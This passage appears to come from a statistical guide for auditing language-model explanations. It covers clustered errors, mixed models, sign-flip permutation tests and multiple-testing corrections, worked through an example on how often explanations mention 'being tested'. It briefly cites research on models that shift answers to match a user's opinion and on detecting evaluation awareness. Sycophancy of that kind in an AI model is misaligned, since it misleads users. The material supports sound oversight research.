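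A mixed logistic model instead gives each prompt its own starting point. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a mention for prompt i are:

log-odds = μ + uᵢ + β · (1 for version A, 0 for version B)

The model treats the prompt effects uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its variance. The odds ratio exp(β) compares the two versions on a single prompt with a given uᵢ, whereas the GEE odds ratio compares their rates averaged over all prompts.

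The two odds ratios differ even if both models fit perfectly. Suppose half of the prompts have mention rates of 10% in B and 50% in A, and the other half have 50% in B and 90% in A. For every prompt, the odds are nine times higher in A than in B. But the average rates are 30% in B and 70% in A, which gives an odds ratio of only 5.4. In general, averaging over prompts with different baseline rates pulls the odds ratio towards 1. Averaging doesn't distort the rate difference, which is 40 points in each half and overall.

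In the worked example, GEE gives an odds ratio of 2.25, the same as the pooled table. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which combines comparisons made within each prompt, gives 2.63. Like a mixed model, it estimates the odds ratio for a given prompt. An auditor should use the GEE estimate for a claim about a whole set of prompts, and the within-prompt estimate for a claim about what rewording does to a single prompt. Comparing a GEE result from one study with a mixed-model result from another can suggest a difference in effect that doesn't exist.

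To answer the broad question about new prompts with a mixed model, the auditor has to include both a prompt effect and a random slope, which lets the effect of version vary between prompts. The simplest mixed model has no random slope and treats the effect of rewording, β, as the same for every prompt. In a linear version fitted to the zeros and ones of the worked example, the standard error of the difference is only 2.9 percentage points, close to the 2.7 points for fixed prompts and less than half of the correct 6.1. With the random slope added, the linear model reproduces the paired t-test in a balanced dataset like this one.

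Leaving out a different term can make the standard error too large instead. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, the first mixed model for six language models on 1,497 shared questions had a random effect only for the subject of each question. It gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two language models. Adding an effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, because the mixed model then accounted for all six language models answering the same questions. The paired calculation, which uses the per-question differences, gave 1.28. Comparing a mixed model's standard error with the one from per-input differences is a simple way to catch either mistake.

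When clustering was weak in the paper's simulations, the fitting software sometimes estimated both the cluster and question variances as exactly zero. The mixed model then became an ordinary regression. An estimate of zero in a small dataset is therefore not good evidence that the explanations are independent.

Logistic models describe clustering on the log-odds scale, where, according to the same paper, the cluster share of variance is larger than the intraclass correlation of the zeros and ones. Using that share in the design-effect formula can therefore overstate the design effect. In the paper's first simulation setting, the share was 0.3 and clusters had about twelve questions, so the formula would give 4.3. The clustered standard error was only 1.4 times the naive one, which implies a design effect of about 2. Gregorich (2014), in *Power Analysis for Logistic Regression Models Fit to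 Clustered Data*, recommends using the ordinary correlation between the zeros and ones to calculate an effective sample size.

### When there are few clusters

A clustered standard error is reliable only if there are enough clusters to measure how much they vary. With twelve clusters, the formula that divides by G² gives too small an estimate on average, because the clusters' results lie closer to their own average than to the true average. The variance estimate is also noisy, as the large influence of prompt 1 shows.

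Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. The central limit theorem (CLT) is the result that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. It justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends.

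For each type of analysis, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true values and simulated 200 datasets for each one at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. For clustered questions, they gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn around an overall average. In small datasets, both the clustered intervals and bootstrap intervals that resampled single questions missed the true average too often.

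The only method with the right coverage at every size was a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster and an explicit distribution for how those rates vary. The comparison favoured this model because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. But it also did well when the researchers changed the distribution of the average rate, so the result does not depend entirely on that advantage. The model covers a single set of scores, so an auditor with prompt pairs would have to extend it to allow correlated rates between the two versions of a prompt.

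The finding is consistent with the results on DROP and MGSM, which have hundreds of clusters, but the worked example has only twelve. Didenko and colleagues, citing a 2015 guide by the economists Cameron and Miller, put the usual minimum at about 50 clusters. They write that tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8 to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

The simplest fix is to divide by G(G − 1) and replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution, which accounts for noise in the estimated variance. That value is 2.20 with 11 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the worked example runs from −3.4 to 23.4 percentage points, instead of −1.9 to 21.9 with 1.96. If the twelve differences came from a normal distribution, these two changes would lower the false-positive rate from about 9% to exactly 5%.

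Software for clustered regressions often makes only part of this correction, so an auditor should check which standard error formula it uses and whether it bases the degrees of freedom on the number of clusters rather than the 480 explanations. For the worked example, a standard GEE calculation gives a p-value of 0.055 for the odds ratio. Correcting the standard error and using the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom raises it to 0.09. This is still below the p-value of 0.13 for the rate difference because the log-odds scale gives the two versions different weights. The auditor should therefore state in the analysis plan whether they will test the odds ratio or the rate difference.

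More complex corrections enlarge the deviations of clusters that pull the estimate strongly towards their own values. These corrections matter most when clusters differ greatly in size or when the regression has other predictors. For twelve pairs of equal size, the textbook formula is enough.

The t distribution does not fully solve the problem, because it assumes roughly normal data. In the worked example, eleven of the differences lie between −2 and 5 mentions, but the twelfth is 14. Bowyer and colleagues also tried t intervals for comparing two models on independent yes-or-no questions. These intervals contained the true difference more often than the usual intervals did, but in the smallest datasets they were more than 100 percentage points wide.

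The wild cluster bootstrap, another remedy in Cameron and Miller's guide, makes less use of the normal distribution. For paired data, it works as follows:

1. Assume that wording makes no difference on average, so each pair's observed difference is pure noise.
2. For each pair, keep the difference or reverse its sign, with equal probability. All 20 explanations of each version stay together.
3. Calculate t for this artificial dataset, including a new standard error.
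4. Repeat the process many times, and count how often t is at least as far from zero as the observed 1.64.

Twelve pairs have 4,096 combinations of signs, so a computer can try them all, which gives a p-value of 0.11. In this simple case, the method is the same as the sign-flip permutation test. In a regression with other predictors, the method applies the random signs to the deviations from a model fitted without the effect of wording.

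### Concepts that never appear in one condition

If none of the 240 explanations in version B mentions a concept, every formula above gives B's rate a standard error of zero, because the rate doesn't vary between prompts. This amounts to assuming that the true rate is exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, where some models' error bars had zero width because they got every question right or every question wrong.

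This can overstate the evidence for a difference when a concept is rare. Suppose version A produces one mention on each of four prompts and version B produces none. The difference is 1.7 percentage points with a paired standard error of 0.7, so t is 2.3 and the p-value is 0.04. But only four pairs differ, and if each direction is equally likely, the two-sided p-value for four differences in the same direction is 0.125. If all four mentions came from a single prompt, t would be exactly 1.

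For a single rate, the Wilson score interval avoids a standard error of zero. When there are no mentions among n independent observations, its 95% upper limit is:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If the 240 explanations were independent, the upper limit on the mention rate would be 1.6%. With an effective sample size of 35, it would be 9.9%, but 35 is a guess based on the design effect for "being tested", because the design effect can't be estimated from zero mentions. Counting prompts instead of explanations is safer. None of the twelve B prompts produced a mention in its 20 explanations, so the share of such prompts that would produce at least one in 20 could still be as high as 24%.

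Logistic models fail differently, since a rate of zero makes the odds ratio infinite. Some programs then print a very large coefficient and standard error, and others stop with a warning. Neither result means that the concept doesn't matter. The auditor can report the counts and use an exact test that keeps all explanations from the same input together.

### Clusters that the dataset does not label

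Every method so far depends on the auditor knowing which explanations belong together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood used a published dataset with 10,000 rows for his experiments on models that change their answers to match a user's opinion. He found only 32 distinct claims in it. The other rows repeat these claims with different descriptions of the user, such as a researcher from Atlanta who thinks private firms have too much influence on the field.

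Suppose an auditor generates one explanation for each of 10,000 rows and gives each row its own input number. Clustering the standard error by input number would then treat all 10,000 explanations as independent, because each cluster would contain only one. If rows that share a claim have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, and each claim has about 312 rows, the design effect is 32. The effective sample size is about 310, and adding more user descriptions could not raise it above 320. For a mention rate of 47%, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the rows were independent. With only 32 claims to use as clusters, the auditor would also need the small-sample corrections.

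When Sood tested whether a classifier could tell from an explanation that a user had swayed the model, he kept all the rows for a claim together so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising claims from its training data. The classifier still did much better on this dataset than on survey questions with 200 claims per run. He suggests that the small number of claims in this dataset is part of the reason, because even different claims share a lot of wording.

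The models in a study can also include duplicates. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models, but two of them, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical proportions of answers on all 214 scenarios that both answered. They concluded that their panel effectively contained nineteen models.

An auditor can find many hidden clusters by removing names and personal details from the prompts, sorting them by the remaining text, and counting how many are distinct. Finding paraphrases and translations requires comparing the prompts' meanings or, better, checking a record of how the dataset's creators produced it. If it is unclear how the dataset was produced, the auditor can calculate the standard error twice, first treating each row as independent and then clustering rows by suspected claim or template. A much larger standard error in the second calculation is strong evidence that the rows are not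 independent. Similar standard errors are reassuring only if there are enough clusters to estimate the variation between them.

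## Permutation tests that keep each input whole

The t-test on the twelve paired differences assumes roughly normal data, which is doubtful here because of prompt 1. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. It compares the observed difference with the differences the same data would give under other assignments of the labels A and B. In the worked example, the two-sided p-value is 0.106 if the auditor keeps each version's explanations together. If the auditor shuffles explanations individually, the p-value is 0.003, close to the misleading chi-square result.

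### Exchangeability

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), a review of these tests, starts from an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claims to be able to taste whether milk was poured into tea or tea into milk. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and presents them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk poured first. If the colleague cannot taste the difference, the probability of a perfect answer is 1/70, which is its p-value.

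A permutation test applies this logic to any measure of difference. The auditor calculates the difference for the actual labels, then recalculates it for every permitted reassignment of the labels:

p = (reassignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one) / (all permitted reassignments)

The actual assignment counts as one of the permutations. If the condition has no effect, the actual assignment is equally likely to have any rank in the list, so the chance that it lands in the top 5% is at most 5%, however many inputs there are.

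The argument works only for reassignments under which the data are exchangeable, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, the reassignment leaves the joint probability distribution of the data unchanged, including the dependence between observations. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) point out in *Multi-level block permutation* that some shuffles of paired or repeated measurements don't preserve the original dependence, and that a test should exclude those shuffles.

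Exchangeability can come from the design of a study. If an auditor picks 12 of 24 prompts at random and rewords them, a permutation test repeats that random choice. In the worked example, every prompt has both versions, so there was no random choice to repeat. The auditor has to assume instead that, if wording made no difference, the two counts for a prompt could just as easily have been swapped.

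Exchangeability can also fail because of a feature that the auditor isn't studying. Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, tested whether one word has a broader range of meaning than another, using a vector for each occurrence. Two words can be equally broad but have vectors that point in different directions. Shuffling the occurrences mixes the directions, so the shuffled groups look broader than either word is. Aligning the average directions before shuffling reduced the rate of false positives by 32.5%.

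### What happens when an auditor shuffles single explanations

If the auditor pools all 480 explanations from the worked example, labels 240 of them A at random, and repeats the labeling many times, the resulting p-value is about 0.003. This is Fisher's exact test done by shuffling instead of with a formula, so it also assumes that the explanations are independent.

Shuffling single explanations separates those that came from the same version of a prompt. Prompt 1 has 14 mentions in version A and none in B, but after shuffling, about seven usually end up under each label. The totals for A and B then differ by much less than they would if each version stayed whole. The standard deviation of the difference is 7.8 mentions when the auditor shuffles single explanations and 15.6 when the auditor swaps whole versions, so the observed difference of 24 is unusual with the first method but fairly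 ordinary with the second.

| What the auditor shuffles | What has to be true if the condition has no effect | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 480 explanations | Explanations are independent and have the same chance of a mention for every prompt | 0.003 |
| The 40 explanations within each prompt | Each prompt has the same mention rate in both versions | 0.001 |
| The two whole versions within each pair | A pair's two counts could equally well have been swapped | 0.106 |

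Shuffling within each prompt is valid for testing a claim about only these 24 activations, and it gives nearly the same answer as the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. To test a claim about new prompts, the auditor has to swap whole versions.

### The sign-flip test by hand

Swapping the two versions of a prompt reverses the sign of its difference, so this permutation test is called a sign-flip test. The twelve differences are 14, −1, 1, 5, 0, 2, −2, 1, 1, −1, 3 and 1, and their sum is 24. Flipping the zero changes nothing, so the other eleven differences give 2¹¹ = 2,048 sign patterns.

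The auditor does not have to list every combination of signs. If every difference were positive, the sum would be 32. Making a difference negative lowers the sum by twice its size, so the sum is at least 24 only when the sizes of the negative differences add up to 4 or less. The 14 and the 5 must therefore stay positive. The other differences are one 3, two 2s and six 1s.

| Differences with a minus sign | Number of patterns |
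| --- | --- |
| None, or up to four 1s | 1 + 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 57 |
| One 2 and up to two 1s | 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 |
| Both 2s | 1 |
| The 3 and at most one 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| **Total** | **109** |

The one-sided p-value is 109/2,048 = 0.053. By symmetry, another 109 patterns give a sum of −24 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 218/2,048 = 0.106. The t-test gave 0.13.

Of the 109 patterns, 52 give a sum of exactly 24. Leaving out these ties would lower the one-sided p-value to 0.028, but the test has to include them because the observed pattern is one of them.

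The test limits the influence of prompt 1. The p-value would be the same for any difference from 5 to 20 mentions on that prompt, because the difference stays positive in all 109 patterns. Removing the pair doubles the two-sided p-value to 0.213, as does removing any other single pair that has to stay positive.

Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, gives a simpler example of the same effect with unpaired data. One author uses a word twice on each of five pages, and another uses it once on each of five pages. Shuffling the pages between the authors gives a p-value of 0.005. If the first author instead uses the word once on four pages and six times on the fifth, the averages stay the same, but the p-value rises to 0.515. This is because shuffling assigns the page with six occurrences to the first author about half the time, and the other nine pages all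 have the same count.

A small p-value can still depend on a single unit. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment that tested whether basketball players at Cornell University were more likely to score after a run of successes. Each player took 100 shots. The original analysis used t-tests and found no effect, but the measure it used tends to be below zero even when shots are random. Later researchers accounted for this by shuffling the order of each player's shots, and found evidence of streaks. A further analysis found that this evidence came entirely from one player, whose p-value was 0.0008. An auditor should therefore repeat a significant test without the most extreme pair and report both results.

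### Shuffling whole inputs in independent groups

If each input appears in only one condition, the auditor shuffles the condition labels across whole inputs. The test uses one number per input, the share of its explanations that mention the concept, so an input's explanations always stay together.

Suppose the 24 counts in the worked example came from unrelated prompts. There are 2,704,156 ways to divide 24 inputs into two groups of twelve. In 366,348 of them, group A has at least 48 mentions, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.135 and a two-sided one of 0.27. The unpaired t-test gave about 0.25.

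Sometimes the auditor should restrict the shuffle further. For example, if both groups contain prompts from several benchmarks, shuffling labels only within each benchmark keeps differences between benchmarks from affecting the result. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason et al., 2026) uses a similar restriction in testing whether image models group pictures of written words by meaning. Because words in the same category might also look alike, the paper compares its scores with those obtained after shuffling the category labels only among words of similar length.

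### Random permutations and the added 1

A computer can check 2,048 sign patterns, or even 2.7 million divisions, but forty pairs already have about a trillion patterns. The usual solution is to draw a random sample of them:

```
d = A minus B for each pair, as mention shares
observed = |sum of d|
r = 0
repeat R times:
    for each pair, choose +1 or -1 with equal probability
    multiply each difference by its sign and add up the results
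    if the absolute value of this sum >= observed:
        r = r + 1
p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)
```

For independent groups, the auditor replaces the two lines inside the loop with code that randomly divides the inputs into groups of the original sizes, and compares the difference between the group means.

Adding 1 to both r and R counts the actual data as one of the reassignments. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the simpler formula r/R produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to R. With R = 20, r/R is at or below 5% when r is 0 or 1, so the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With R = 1,000, it is 5.1%.

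The error matters much more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none of which has a real effect, with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would get r = 0, and the formula r/R would give them a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple tests could remove these false results. An auditor who tests 2,000 concepts with 999 permutations each should expect about two of them.

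*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact if the random reassignments are all distinct and differ from the original. If the computer can draw the same reassignment twice, the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large. The excess can be considerable when there are few distinct reassignments, but then it is easier to go through all of them.

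The number of permutations also determines how precisely the auditor knows the p-value. In an example from Koplenig, a p-value of 0.009 from 1,000 permutations has a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.017, so it is unclear whether the result is below a 1% threshold. With 100,000 permutations, the interval is 0.0084 to 0.0096.

### The smallest possible p-value

The strongest result a sign-flip test can give is that all n non-zero differences have the same sign. Only that pattern and its mirror image are then as extreme as the data, so the smallest two-sided p-value is:

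2 / 2ⁿ

With five pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test can never reach the 5% level. With six pairs, the minimum is 0.031. The worked example has eleven non-zero pairs and a minimum of about 0.001. For independent groups, the minimum is 2 divided by the number of ways to form the groups, which is 0.10 for three inputs per group and 0.029 for four.

Drawing more explanations per input cannot lower this minimum once every pair has a non-zero difference. If a pair's difference is zero, as it is for prompt 5, more explanations might turn it into a small difference, which would add one pair to n. If the auditor drew twice as many explanations and every count doubled, the permutation p-value would still be 0.106, while the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel p-value would fall sharply.

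The minimum is most restrictive for rare concepts. If a concept appears in only two of the twelve A prompts and in no B prompt, n is 2 and the p-value is 0.5. Koplenig found a similar case in the works of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, where the word "printed" occurs on only two pages, both by Austen. The exact one-sided p-value from shuffling pages is 0.21, but the t-test gives 0.06. The permutation result is more appropriate because two occurrences are weak evidence.

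### Equal averages with unequal spread

Shuffling whole inputs tests whether the two conditions have the same distribution of mention shares, but an auditor usually wants to know only whether the averages differ. Conditions can have the same average but different spreads, for example if evaluation transcripts produce either many mentions or none while real conversations all produce a few. The shuffled differences then have the wrong variance.

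Let condition A have m inputs with variance σ_A², and condition B have n inputs with variance σ_B². The two variances are:

true variance of the difference = σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n

variance under shuffling ≈ σ_A²/n + σ_B²/m

Shuffling in effect divides each condition's variance by the other condition's sample size. This gives the correct standard error if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances, but otherwise the error can be large. Suppose A has 10 transcripts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and B has 40 with a standard deviation of 10. The true standard error of the difference is 9.6 points, but the shuffled differences have a standard error of only 5.7. By these large-sample formulas, a test at the 5% level would find a difference about 25% of the time when the averages are equal. If the standard deviations were swapped, so that the larger group varied more, the test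 would almost never find a difference.

Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn that such a test can also lead to the wrong conclusion about which average is higher. If A's true average is slightly below B's, nearly half of the false alarms in this example would suggest that A's is higher.

Their remedy is to studentize the difference, which means dividing it by its estimated standard error:

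t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/m + s_B²/n)

Here s_A² and s_B² are the observed variances of the input shares. The auditor recalculates the whole expression, including the denominator, after every shuffle. If the averages are equal and the samples are large, t then has the same distribution under shuffling as it has in reality. The test also remains exact if the input shares in the two sets have identical distributions.

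Ritzwoller and colleagues tested this on data from a 2009 survey of 50,742 workers in the United States. They shifted the logarithms of men's and women's earnings so that both groups had the same average, then drew samples of 100 people with varying proportions of men. The ordinary permutation test found a difference too often, especially when they reduced the spread of women's earnings. The studentized test had about the right error rate.

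Studentizing does not change the result in the worked example, because with equal group sizes, or with sign flips, t ranks the reassignments in the same order as the simple difference. When comparing medians, however, an ordinary permutation test can be unreliable even with equal group sizes. In simulations by Chung and Romano with 401 observations from each of two normal distributions, one much wider than the other, an ordinary one-sided permutation test of the medians wrongly found a difference 22% of the time at the 5% level, compared with 5.3% for the studentized version. With groups of only 13 and 21, even the studentized test was wrong 15% of the time.

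### Skewed effects and few clusters

The sign-flip test has a similar weakness. It assumes that, if wording makes no difference on average, positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely. Suppose benchmark wording removes one mention for 90% of prompts and adds nine for the other 10%, so the average effect is zero. In 28% of studies with twelve pairs, all the prompts would come from the 90%, so every difference would be −1 and the p-value would be 0.0005. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that benchmark wording reduces mentions on average.

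The t-test cannot solve this problem either, because twelve identical differences have a standard error of zero. Solving it requires more pairs. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the error rate of the sign-flip test approaches the chosen level as the number of pairs grows, even if the differences are skewed. Twelve pairs are too few to rely on that result, particularly when one difference is as large as prompt 1's.

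Many studies have a few large clusters, such as five templates with fifty prompts each. Canay, Romano and Shaikh developed a method for this case in *Randomization Tests Under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (2017). The auditor calculates one average difference per template and flips the signs of those averages. The templates can have different variances, but each average must be distributed roughly symmetrically around the true effect. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) explains that some symmetry assumption is unavoidable here because a small, fixed number of clusters is too few to estimate reliably how much clusters vary.

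Averaging over fifty prompts makes symmetry more plausible for variation within a template, but it does not help if a few templates respond much more strongly than the rest. With five templates, the smallest possible p-value is also 0.0625, however many prompts each template contains.

### Blocks within blocks

When inputs belong to larger families, the auditor has to decide which levels to shuffle. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a guide for brain-imaging research, describes two options. Within-block shuffling rearranges observations only inside their own block. Whole-block shuffling rearranges the blocks themselves and keeps the order inside each one. If the test flips signs instead, the whole-block version flips every sign in a block together.

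In the worked example, suppose prompts 1 to 3 came from one template, 4 to 6 from another, and so on. For a claim about templates in general, the auditor adds up the differences within each template, which gives 14, 7, 0 and 3. The three non-zero sums are all positive, so the p-value is 2/2³ = 0.25, the smallest possible with three non-zero sums. Flipping the twelve pairs separately gives 0.106, but that treats prompts from one template as independent.

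Winkler and colleagues extended these options to several levels of nesting. *Longitudinal changes of ADHD symptoms in association with white matter microstructure*, a study of attention disorders in children, used them because some of the children were siblings. It swapped whole families only with families of the same size, and also swapped siblings within a family. An auditor with independent groups of templates can likewise swap whole templates that have equal numbers of prompts. If the sizes all differ, few swaps are possible, so it helps to write the same number of prompts for each template.

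### Permutation tests on whole texts

Corpus linguists use these tests to compare word frequencies. Bestgen compared British and American English using the Fisher-Pitman test, a permutation test on whole texts, which gave far more reliable results than the chi-square test.

Koplenig compared the complete works of Austen and Shakespeare, about 1.7 million words. He cut them into pages of 250 words, shuffled the pages between the two authors 100,000 times, and counted how often the difference in a word's frequency was at least as large as the real one. The one-sided p-value was 0.27 for "brother" and 0.004 for "woman". For "he" and "she", no shuffle matched the real difference. He reported these p-values as zero, but adding 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles would make them about 0.00001.

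He then repeated the analysis with segments of other lengths. For "woman", the p-value rose steadily with segment length:

| Words per segment | p-value for "woman" |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 |

Koplenig treats segment length as a free choice and suggests trying several. But if neighbouring pages resemble each other, the p-value should rise as segments get longer, because using shorter segments counts the same evidence several times. For example, a novel with a female main character mentions women on many pages. A claim about how the two authors write in general would have to treat each whole play or novel as one unit. Koplenig does not make such a claim, since he argues that an author's complete works are not a sample of anything.

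*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) shuffles whole documents. Mildenberger compared 919 transcripts of debates in the Irish parliament from 2001 to 2010 with 925 from the previous decade. The standard log-likelihood test found that about 40% of the 193,170 different words were significantly more common in one decade than in the other, at the 5% level. To see how many of these could be due to chance, he randomly assigned the transcripts to the two groups 100 times, so that no real difference remained. In most of these random divisions, the log-likelihood test still marked many more words than the expected 5%, while the permutation test usually did not.

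Document-level p-values are usually, but not always, larger than those from the standard test. In a small example with Reuters news articles, the p-value for "acquire" rose from 0.0003 to 0.005, while the p-value for "125" fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

Mildenberger's test assumes that the documents in the two groups are similar in type and length. He considers it suitable for comparing parliamentary debates from different years, but not poems with short stories. The same caution applies to comparing evaluation transcripts with real conversations. The test also works with any measure of difference, so he suggests using p-values to decide which words to keep, then ranking those words by the ratio of their frequencies in the two groups.

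Each shuffle in his software applies to all the words at once, which saves time and preserves the correlations between them. The main drawback is that the method needs many shuffles. With tens of thousands of words, each p-value has to be very small to count as significant, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value with R shuffles is 2/(R + 1). He recommends running a few thousand shuffles for every word, then doing a much longer run for the words that still have small p-values.

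## Correcting for many candidate concepts

The worked example has one concept, "being tested", but an auditor can check the same explanations for many others. Suppose the auditor lists 500 concepts before seeing any explanations and runs a sign-flip test on each. If the two conditions do not differ at all, up to 25 concepts on average will have a p-value below 5%, and at least one almost certainly will.

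The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features. Researchers often look for the features that matter to a task by checking which ones correlate with the task's labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that neither this method nor three other common ones limits the share of false discoveries.

### Which error rate to control

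The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the concepts the auditor reports. If no concept truly differs, everything reported is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise they diverge. With a false discovery rate of 5%, an auditor who reports 40 concepts should expect about two to be false, whereas a family-wise error rate of 5% means there is at least a 95% chance that none is.

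The family-wise error rate suits a claim about one concept, because readers will repeat that claim without mentioning the other 499 tests. For a shortlist, the false discovery rate is a better fit. If the auditor plans to retest every shortlisted concept with new prompts, a few false leads do little harm, and a stricter rule would miss real differences.

A false discovery rate applies only to the whole list of concepts that pass. Suppose 100 concepts pass, of which 95 are real but uninteresting, such as lettered options and greetings, and five are false. The list meets the 5% target, but if the auditor picks out the six concepts related to deception, all five false ones could be among them. This risk is realistic because benchmark prompts and ordinary requests differ in many superficial ways. The primary concepts named in the plan should therefore form a separate group with its own correction.

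The auditor should also fix the error rate in advance. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* as a requirement that depends on the application, and warn against optimizing it.

### Four procedures

All four procedures start from a p-value for each of m concepts. The steps below use a target of 5%.

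1. Bonferroni: report every concept with a p-value of at most 0.05/m.
2. Holm: sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. Stop at the first one above its limit and report those before it.
3. Benjamini-Hochberg: sort the p-values in the same way and give the one at rank k a limit of k × 0.05/m. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and report that concept and all those ranked before it.
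4. Benjamini-Yekutieli: do the same, but first divide every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, and the other two control the false discovery rate. Bonferroni works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With 500 concepts, the p-value limit for each concept is 0.0001, so the probability of any false positive is at most 500 × 0.0001 = 5%. Holm gives the same guarantee and never reports fewer concepts, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

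The following table applies the procedures to ten invented p-values. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005 for every concept.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
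| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.520 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Six p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni reports two concepts, Holm three, Benjamini-Hochberg five and Benjamini-Yekutieli one.

Benjamini-Hochberg includes the fourth concept, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its limit, because the fifth concept's p-value is within its limit. This step is easy to miss. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (2026), a study of brain recordings, gives a formula that keeps only the features whose p-values are within their own limits. In this table, that formula would keep the fifth concept and drop the fourth, even though the fourth has the smaller p-value.

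Benjamini-Yekutieli reports fewer concepts than Bonferroni here because it divides the limits by 2.93. For 500 concepts the divisor is 6.79, so its limit is lower than Bonferroni's for the first six ranks. If the auditor expects only a few differences, Holm is the better choice. It works under any kind of dependence, and because it keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%, it also keeps the false discovery rate below 5%.

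Software often prints adjusted p-values, which the auditor can compare directly with 0.05. For Holm's method, the software multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next by 9, and so on, which gives 0.010, 0.036, 0.048, 0.147 and 0.144 for the first five concepts. The fifth value is smaller than the fourth, so the software raises it to 0.147, creating a tie. Such ties are common. When *evalci* compared the published scores of nine language models on the MMLU benchmark, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking had the same Holm-adjusted p-value, 0.065.

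In *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026), the choice of procedure changes the result. The paper tests eight patterns in genetic data against 50 biological categories, so Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/400 = 0.000125, and three results pass. Benjamini-Hochberg adds a fourth because its limit at rank four is 0.0005. The paper uses Bonferroni for its main result but also reports the fourth one, and argues that the pattern behind it is almost certainly real. Reporting both results is informative, as long as the auditor decided beforehand which one would count.

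### Synonyms and concepts that exclude each other

Concepts on a list are rarely independent. If explanations of benchmark prompts mention "exam" more often by chance, they will probably also mention "test" and "evaluation" more often.

Positively correlated tests are usually less likely than independent tests to produce at least one false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions, and tested all six pairs. The chance of at least one false positive was 19.2%, compared with 26.5% for independent tests, because pairs that share a model tend to give similar results. The Bonferroni correction lowered it to 4.2%.

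Bonferroni and Holm remain valid for correlated concepts but can be much stricter than necessary. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) describes an extreme case in which the tests form blocks, and all tests in a block always give the same result. If 500 concepts consisted of 100 groups of five perfect synonyms, the auditor would need to correct for only 100 tests. Bonferroni's limit for 500 would then hold the family-wise error rate at 1% instead of 5%. Merging obvious synonyms before the analysis avoids some of this loss, provided nobody looks at the conditions while deciding what to merge.

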